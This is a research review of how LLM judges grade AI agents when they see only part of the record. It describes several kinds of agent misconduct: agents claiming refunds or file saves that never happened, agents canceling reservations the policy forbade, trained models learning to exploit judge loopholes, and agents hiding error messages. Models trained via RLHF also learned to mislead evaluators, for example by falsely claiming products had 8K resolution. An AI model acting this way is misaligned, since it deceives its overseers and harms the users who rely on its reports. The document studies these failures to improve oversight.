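Across 2,160 episodes, the judge in Im's study gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% but matched the benchmark's score in 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of those that the benchmark passed.

The benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the human label in 81.8% of episodes, and the judge's verdict matched it in 58.4%. Passing every episode would have matched the human label in 56.8%.

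Some of the failures were forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. Without safeguards, forbidden writes occurred in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones.

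The main judge passed all 11 forbidden writes in the human-labelled sample. Im then tried three models as judges on full transcripts, with and without the company's policy. In the table, a wrong decision is any error in whether, when or how to change the database, including the forbidden writes, and discrimination compares wrong decisions with fully correct episodes.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions flagged (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Discrimination |
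|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.23 |
| Simple write check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.59 |

In the same transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 34 wrong decisions and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6. Neither model had the policy, so the difference must come from how they used what they saw. This supports the rival explanation more strongly than any of Advani's comparisons do.

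A judge needs the policy to recognise a forbidden write, yet the two GPT-4.1 models did no better with it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures, so its discrimination fell by nearly half. Some of those 40 verdicts may be defensible, because the annotators accepted an episode as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if there were missteps along the way, and a judge reading the rules strictly might not.

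The simple write check uses no language model. It checks whether the database changed and whether the task called for any change. It was bound to catch all 11 forbidden writes, because Im's definition of them includes an unexpected change. It missed 29 other wrong decisions, mostly because the agent made an expected change at the wrong time or with the wrong content. For each task, it also needs one fact from the answer key, which the judges didn't have.

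### Credit for work that never happened

The clearest misreadings come from *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents. It ran 42 models on 233 tasks, and an LLM judge contributed to 4,096 of the scores. Simple rules flagged 182 positive scores for runs with little sign of real work. A second model reviewed the full record of each run and found 143 of these scores unsupported.

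| Pattern | What the judge gave credit for | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | An agent that repeated itself until it ran out of space and left the task unfinished | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | An answer that appeared only in the judge's own marking scheme | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool call | Text that looked like a command but never ran | 20 |
| Unstable output | Incomplete or garbled output | 7 |
| Timeout | A run that exceeded its time limit | 4 |

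In one rubric-leakage case, the agent had to find unusual values in a table and answered that there were none. The judge praised it for finding the two named in the marking scheme. In a pseudo-tool-call case, the agent had to identify the disease that killed a book's author and save the answer to a file. It typed the right answer inside something resembling a save command, but no file appeared, and the judge still awarded full marks.

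The judge had the final files and only a summary of each run, so missing evidence may have contributed to some of these errors. Missing evidence can't explain the table case, where the agent's answer was short and plainly wrong. The 143 cases are 3.5% of the scores that involved the judge. They don't measure the judge's overall bias, because the review covered only suspicious positive scores and could not have found good work that the judge marked too low.

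Models running on the researchers' own hardware accounted for 124 of the cases, including every deadlock loop. In a separate check of 100 runs, the review halved the average gap between the benchmark's scores and those of human experts, from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How a claim takes the place of a check

Suppose a support agent writes "Your refund has been processed" but never calls the payment tool. A judge with the whole transcript could catch this in four steps:

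1. Work out what change the customer's request requires.
2. Look for the tool call that makes the change.
3. Check that the call used the right details and that the tool reported success.
4. Check that the policy allowed it.

Step 2 is the hard one because no line of the transcript records that the refund didn't happen. The judge has to notice that a tool call is missing. But its prompt asks whether the agent completed the task, and it can take the answer straight from the closing message. A judge that does this has no reason to carry out the other steps.

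This account explains why removing the closing message might help and why a general checklist might not. The first item on Advani's checklist asks whether the agent executed all the required tool calls, and a judge can answer yes based on the agent's claim that it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with or without the checklist. Forbidden writes need a slightly different explanation, since the agent's claim may be true. In those cases, the judge seems to treat giving customers what they asked for as success, and omits step 4.

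Trusting the claim is also a reasonable shortcut in many settings. The tau2-bench data contain 8,146 successes and 616 false successes. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, a judge that accepted every such claim would be right about 93% of the time, though it would pass every false success. In the AppWorld runs, accepting every claim would be right only 29% of the time.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives examples of judges repeating an agent's mistake. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge credited it with applying the filter. In another case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. That judge had no screenshot, but a better view of the final page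 generally didn't help much. When GPT-4o mini judged from the agent's reasoning and actions alone, 60.7% of the runs it passed were real successes. Adding a screenshot raised this to 64.5%, and adding both a screenshot and a text description of the page gave 62.1%.

Judges can do much better with a specific list of things to look for. Mohammadi's judge did when it checked each step of a refund against the written procedure, but it still passed most of the invented promises because it did not check whether any step supported them.

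The most important steps to check are those that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each extra deviation in such a step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts the agent's claims, works out what would have to be true for them to hold, and runs checks. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, it judged more accurately than the best ordinary LLM judge in the comparison.

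### Strict rules and strict judges

Benchmarks' official rules can also fail successful work. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' official rules. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed were failures. Of the runs the official rules passed, 83.8% were successful, but the rules passed only 55.9% of all successful runs. One rule rejected an agent's correct answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent gave it in a full sentence instead of the name alone.

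The published percentages for one of the benchmarks, WebArena, are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them.

| Grader | Successful runs passed (of 119) | Failed runs passed (of 191) | Overall pass rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 106 | 45 | 49% | 0.66 |
| Official rules | 64 | 17 | 26% | 0.45 |

The true success rate was 38%, so the judge was too generous and the rules were too harsh. The judge was still better than the rules at telling good runs from bad ones. Treating the official rules as the truth would have made the judge look far more lenient than it was. But on another benchmark, WorkArena++, the judge gave two of the four agents lower success rates than the experts did.

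Judges that see the full record don't always lean towards passing, either. In *AgentLTL* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the complete record of tool use for 1,917 runs and decided whether the record supported every factual claim in the answer. It accepted 6.4% of the answers, compared with 20.9% for a rule-based check. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, which implies that they both accepted only about 2.5% of answers. The judge was stricter overall, but it also accepted some answers that the rule rejected. Without human labels, it is unclear which was more accurate.

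The wording of the question may explain part of this strictness. Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent completed the task, so they could accept the agent's claim as the answer, but a judge that must find support for every claim cannot do that.

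## What happens when a model is trained or revised against a grader with a partial view?

Training reinforces whatever the grader passes, so runs that the grader wrongly passes can become more common even if the grader never changes. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate afterwards.

### How a small grading error becomes a target

Some LLM judges accept useless strings, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as correct answers to maths problems. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these strings a model would learn to produce. They used GRPO, a training method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely.

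A string can earn reward only if the model happens to write it and the judge passes it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × p × f.

A string's exposure is N × p × f, the expected number of rewards it earns per training step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses that consist of the string, and f is the judge's false-pass rate for it. The experiments used 256 responses per step, so a string that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time would earn about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time would earn about 1.2. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. The first string to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6.

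All 12 cases involved hard problems, and the way GRPO scales rewards explains why. If a share q of a group of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The weight is about 2.5 if only one answer passes and 0.5 if six pass. On a hard problem, the useless string may be the only answer that passes, in which case it gets the weight of 2.5.

The original model wrote such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. Runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The judges also had reference answers, so the experiment doesn't test a partial view. But the formula shows why faults outside the grader's view are a concern. If a careless run looks identical to a careful one to the grader, it passes just as often, and its exposure depends only on how often the model is careless.

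A search over prompts can exploit grading errors even when no model is trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any ratings, and the system recorded a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. Wahi concludes that such a loop optimizes toward the evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out.

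### True return and apparent return

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what happened. It considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer.

A policy π is the rule by which the model chooses its actions. A run s passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and its true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards of those states, possibly with later rewards discounted. The policy's true value is its average return,

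J(π) = E[G(s)].

The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and holds a belief B about which runs could have produced it. The return that the evaluator's feedback implies is therefore an average over those possible runs:

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s)).

A policy's apparent value J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over its runs. If the training software is built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything, it learns G_obs and uses it in place of G. With unlimited comparisons, it then selects the policy with the highest J_obs, which may not have the highest J.

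For each run, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. The two failures compare a policy π with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** π has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. The evaluator overestimates its work more, and it looks better.
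- **Overjustification:** π has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference. The evaluator underestimates its work less, but the work is worse.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week.

Their theorem compares policy a, which is truly optimal but does not have the highest apparent value, with policy b, which has the highest apparent value but is not truly optimal. If any given state always produces the same observation, b must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a.

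The theorem follows from the definitions. For any run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Policy b has a higher J_obs and a lower J than policy a, so the left-hand side is larger for b. The right-hand side must be larger too, so b must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

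In deceptive inflation, the grader's view stays fixed while training shifts the model towards work that the grader overrates. The experiments above instead measured inflation by changing the grader's view of the same work.

The theorem also doesn't imply that every partial view causes harm. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule and knows exactly which policy produced the runs. This is the ideal grader again, whose average score is correct however little it sees. But training changes the policy. A grader may know that 5% of clean-looking logs hide a failure when training starts, and still assume 5% when the true figure has reached 90%.

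### An agent that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a suffix to its command that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show a failed installation but still records a successful one.

Let p be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds, and r the extra harm the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, which is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. The table uses r = 1 and h = 0.5.

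| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

Hiding the error makes a failure look like −2 instead of −4. If p is 0.5, an agent that logs its errors has a true and apparent value of 3.5. An agent that hides them has a true value of 3.0 and an apparent value of 4.5, so training selects hiding. The 1.5 difference between the hiding agent's apparent and true values is the average overestimation error.

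In general, a log that mentions only the drivers has an apparent return of 1 − h(5 + r), and an honest failure has one of −4. Hiding therefore pays when

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent gains by hiding failures unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log omits one. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. An evaluator who starts out 50% sure may be quite accurate about an untrained agent, but after training in this example, every silent log omits a failure.

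Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. Suppose that p is only 0.1, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and that h is 0.9. Stopping has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4, because the evaluator thinks it is probably a hidden failure. Attempting the installation with full logging has a true and apparent return of −2.5, the best apparent return available. The agent therefore learns to overjustify, attempting an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

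When p is above zero but below one third, training does not produce the right policy at any level of suspicion. Stopping looks identical to a hidden failure, but an attempt with hidden errors also has some chance of a visible success, so the attempt always looks better than stopping.

### An agent that pays to prove its work

The second example reverses the logging setup. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The agent can instead print a long record that proves the installation succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes this record, which carries a penalty of r. Let d, the evaluator's trust, be the probability they give to a successful installation when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

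With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are as follows.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value, d = 0.1 | Apparent value, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install with the long record | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The agent learns to print the long record if the evaluator is distrustful, and to stop after Python and take credit for an installation it never attempted if the evaluator is trusting. The learned behavior changes at d = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 30% here. Default logging is the best policy, but it never has the highest apparent value, because stopping after Python produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

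Lang and colleagues checked both examples in simulation, with synthetic evaluators whose beliefs they set. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy example it matched the prediction in all but four settings. The simulations confirm the calculations but don't show how often real training produces these failures.

A support agent could fail in the same two ways. If the grader reads only the reply, the agent can skip the eligibility check without lowering its score, and any small reward for speed makes skipping it the higher-scoring policy. If the grader marks down replies that don't mention a check, the agent may learn to recite every step to a customer who only wanted a refund.

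### Which assumptions fit AI graders

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators are "Boltzmann rational", preferring one run to another with probability σ(β × the difference in apparent return), where β measures how consistently they choose. They acknowledge that people don't behave this way, but expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. The belief B can be any probability distribution, even a badly mistaken one, but it must stay fixed as the policy changes.

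Little of this depends on the evaluator being human. When a developer uses a judge's score directly as the reward, training maximises the average score. If that score is on the same scale as the true return, it can replace G_obs. The theorem's proof by subtraction still works, and it no longer needs an assumption about how people make choices. A fixed belief is also more realistic for an AI grader, because a judge whose weights and prompt don't change can't adjust when agents start hiding their errors, whereas a human evaluator might notice.

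The worked examples carry over less well. Their thresholds depend on a stable belief about unseen events, but Mohammadi's reply-only judge changed many of its verdicts after a routine software update. The model also assumes that observations depend only on the environment's state, not directly on the agent's actions, so it leaves out agents that lie about what they did. Most AI graders read the agent's own account of its work, and the false successes in Advani's data suggest that some accept it without checking. An agent trained against such a grader could lie in its account, which is easier than hiding an error message.

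Finally, the theorem compares optimal policies. Real training stops long before a policy is optimal, and as the planted strings showed, a model may never discover a behaviour that would be rewarded.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the developer knows what the evaluator believed happened in a run, the training software can credit the feedback to that believed run instead of the actual one. Lang and colleagues prove that this narrows the possible return functions but may not settle which is correct, and they call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. Two return functions produce the same feedback if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation, so more comparisons can't separate them.

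In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without the error-hiding suffix. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, adding 100 points to success with the suffix and subtracting 100 from success without it would not change any of the feedback. Software that learned this return function would train the agent to use the suffix every time, even though its model of the evaluator's belief was correct.

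The NumPy example has no such ambiguity because the software can separate the values of the two actions that could produce the silent log, stopping and installing NumPy quietly. It can work out the value of stopping from runs whose logs are unambiguous, then subtract that to find the value of the quiet installation.

Correcting for the evaluator's belief produced the right policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one. The exception was the CUDA example with p = h = 0.5, where the agent still hid its errors. One of the three successes also left the return function ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than uncorrected training does. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred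 return.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's belief about every possible run of a realistic agent. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model the evaluator's beliefs about features, which are properties of a run that the evaluator cares about. A run's true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value, and the evaluator applies the same values to the strengths they believe are present. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and people watching the video thought the hand had grasped the ball. Software that accounts for this mistake can infer that people value grasping and stop rewarding the hover.

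The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across the various observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Suppose the features of a refund run are "correct refund" and "eligibility checked", and the evaluator assumes every refund followed a check. If refund runs get 8 points, the feedback shows only that the two features are worth 8 together. If the evaluator also gives 3 points to a run in which the agent checks eligibility and correctly refuses a refund, the check must be worth 3 and the refund 5. An unchecked refund should therefore earn 5 points, although the evaluator would have given it 8.

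The software can apply this correction only if it detects that the check didn't happen. The method can therefore help when the grader received a shortened transcript and the developer kept the full one, but not when the evidence no longer exists.

Developers don't know an evaluator's exact list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true beliefs, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this proposal is theoretical and they don't test it experimentally. An AI grader might be an easier first test than a person, since a developer can run it thousands of times on altered views to infer its assumptions.

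### Revising work on a blind judge's advice

Revision loops give more direct evidence that what the judge can see matters. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers using comments from either a blind or an informed judge, then checked the results automatically. In a control condition, they simply told the models to revise.

The main test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or format. The test covered 1,080 responses and 1,664 constraints. HaluEval tests question answering and GSM8K tests school maths.

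| After one revision | IFEval constraints met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| With a blind judge's advice | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| With an informed judge's advice | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| With a correct report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's advice was worse than no advice. With the advice, the model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When asked to revise without advice, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the model broke the other 146 as a side effect of other changes. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds of advice. With repeated requests to revise and no advice, it ended at 90%.

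This harm comes from false alarms, whereas deceptive inflation depends on overestimates. The model follows bad advice and damages work that was already correct, rather than learning to exploit the grader. A grader that makes more false alarms when evidence is missing may therefore do more harm in a revision loop than a lenient one, which wouldn't prompt the changes.

The blind judge on IFEval is an extreme case because it saw only the response, without the instruction. In a follow-up on the 300 responses, it also saw the user's request with the constraints removed, as if they were in a system prompt hidden from the judge. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the source, which is a common setup. Revising on its advice lowered the score by 3.7 points, but simply asking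 for a revision lowered it by 3.0, so much of the drop may not have been due to the judge.

On GSM8K, the bare request to revise did the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its constraints but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so a request to revise prompts it to change a correct answer.

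These results used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the blind judge's advice again lowered scores on all three benchmarks, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points, while the informed judge's advice raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7. The blind and informed versions of each judge differed only in what they saw, so that explains the difference in results. Acting only on the most severe complaint reduced the harm from the blind Gemini judge's advice on IFEval by about 60%.

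### Training against evaluators who see too little

The best-known training experiment used human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

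A program earned full reward if it passed just the two easiest tests, although each problem had 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people devised, and its code was harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They found that in one of the question-answering set-ups, the reward model received the question and two possible answers but never the passage, so it had little basis for rewarding correct answers. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that training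 on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Because the reward model wasn't given the passage, that part of the study is an accidental example of training against a grader with a partial view. Wen and colleagues compared each model with its untrained version, not with one trained against a reward model that had the passage, so the comparison can't show how much harm the omission did.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison with an AI evaluator. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers who wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, either right after the advice or after also learning how the purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on each kind of feedback.

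The true outcome score was based on the hidden table. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When feedback was immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the true outcome score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction and the true outcome score both improved, and the chatbot admitted that no product met the requirement. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

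This is close to the situation that Lang and colleagues describe. An evaluator who must predict the outcome relies on a belief that the chatbot can influence. Showing the evaluator the outcome first removes most of that influence. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulated outcome helps, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations.

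Training can also fail when the grader doesn't have the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. When the evaluator had no correct answers, accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model being trained had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The 1% result is surprising, since the same trick could still have earned rewards on the other 99% of prompts. The paper notes that stopping training early avoids the collapse but leaves the evaluator just as easy to fool.

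Both experiments changed what the evaluator knew and produced very different models. Liang and colleagues added the consequences of the advice, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* added an answer key, but neither hid part of an agent's record. No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent twice, changing only whether the judge could see the agent's tool results. The prediction that agents will learn to skip the steps a grader can't see therefore rests on theory and on these related experiments.

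## Does it help to let the grader answer that it cannot tell?

The simplest remedy for missing evidence is to let the grader abstain instead of forcing it to pass or fail every run. This helps only if graders abstain on the right runs and the people who use the scores count abstentions in a way that agents can't exploit.

### Fact-checking with the evidence removed

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. A judge read each claim with a packet of short passages and answered "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". In one condition, the packet mixed the claim's annotated evidence with passages written about other claims. In the second, it held only passages about other claims, so the judge should normally have answered "not enough information".

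| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supplied: gave a verdict | 203 | 146 |
| Evidence supplied: "not enough information" | 93 | 151 |
| Evidence supplied: correct answers, including correct abstentions | 186 | 156 |
| Evidence withheld: gave a verdict | 43 | 21 |
| Evidence withheld: verdict matched the dataset's label | 27 | 17 |

Without the evidence, the small judge abstained on 86% of claims and the large one on 93%. When they did give a verdict, it matched the label 63% of the time for the small judge and 81% for the large one, compared with 35% for picking "supported" or "refuted" at random. Memory likely helped, since the claims are public and may have been in the models' training data. Pavlíček and colleagues add that a passage written for one claim sometimes bears on another. Such a passage can also mislead, as when a longer procedure built on the 9B model rejected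 the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365.

Knowledge from training would help a judge much less in grading agents. That knowledge doesn't include whether yesterday's refund went out, so a judge that guesses can rely only on how such runs usually end. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that a judge that has to use its prior beliefs may mark down a valid approach it doesn't know.

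The larger judge's caution led to errors when the evidence was there. One claim named two men who had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the 27B judge abstained, while the 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had. If every verdict given without evidence counts as an error, the larger judge would be more accurate overall only if at least about 58% of the claims lacked their evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed in how readily they gave a verdict and were not distinguishing claims with evidence from claims without it. They had developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

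When judges grade agents' runs, their procedure also affects how often they abstain. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took runs that judges had assessed correctly and hid some of the steps. When they merged several tool calls into one or hid work delegated to another agent, about 31% of the correct judgments became wrong verdicts or abstentions. Judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while judges that first had to list the evidence and decide whether it was enough tended to abstain.

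A judge that assesses the evidence first and may abstain can score worse than one that answers directly. On one benchmark, when tool calls were merged, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 33% of its correct judgments if it assessed the evidence first and 18% if it answered directly. But a developer can see an abstention and supply the missing record, whereas a wrong verdict looks the same as a correct one. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of all the lost judgments.

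### Abstentions that the judge did not make

The answer "not enough information" sometimes comes from software that checks the judge's reply, not from the judge itself. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in the companion study *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the errors of a system whose software replaces unsupported verdicts with abstentions. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

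In 33 cases, the system abstained on a claim with a definite answer even though the judge had all the annotated evidence. The judge had abstained in 15 cases, and the rules had replaced its verdict with an abstention in the other 18. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed a correct verdict 10 times, produced a correct abstention 5 times, and replaced one wrong answer with another 9 times.

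The most harmful rule required a second review of claims that report what someone said. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The rule matched reporting verbs, so a claim that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared" triggered it, as did the noun "states" in a claim about Nigerian public revenue.

In a test of ten judges without that rule, the remaining rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22 correct abstentions. The effect ranged from a net gain of four correct answers for one judge to a net loss of fifteen for another. Even so, the judges themselves made 391 of the 476 abstentions on claims with a definite label. A developer therefore needs to record the judge's answer before any rules change it, because otherwise the abstention rate may reflect formatting mistakes as much as missing evidence.

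### Seeing both sides and choosing one

Judges also make too little use of a verdict for mixed evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges 150 claims that a dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, and showed them all the evidence. Even with a prompt that described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of its use, the judges chose "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims. With a neutral prompt that only named the options, they did so on 59% to 64%. They also chose a side on 9% to 29% of 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence.

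Xu then had each judge list the evidence on both sides before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims, down from 44, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 33, down from 45. Mistral Small 4 got worse, going from 32 to 37. In 18 of the 27 remaining cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of the 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, the judge had listed evidence against the verdict it then gave.

Neither voting nor a confidence threshold is a reliable fix. An older panel of three judges wrongly took a side on 28 of the 150 claims. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 on these errors and 0.93 on correct verdicts, too close for a threshold to separate them.

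The error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not have people recheck, and some are debatable. For example, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia is labeled "conflicting". The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease, so answering "refuted" is not clearly wrong.

### Noticing what is absent

A grader can abstain because of missing evidence only if it notices that the evidence is missing. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave models the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached an average F1 of 71%. Finding added lines was far easier, and three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

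Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Software that trims a transcript can add such markers where it cuts, but it can't mark a step that the agent never took.

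The weakness persists in newer tests that are closer to grading. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judges compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Some notes were accurate, and others were copies with a fact removed, added or altered. The study measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the accurate note, with 0.5 expected by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one was missing.

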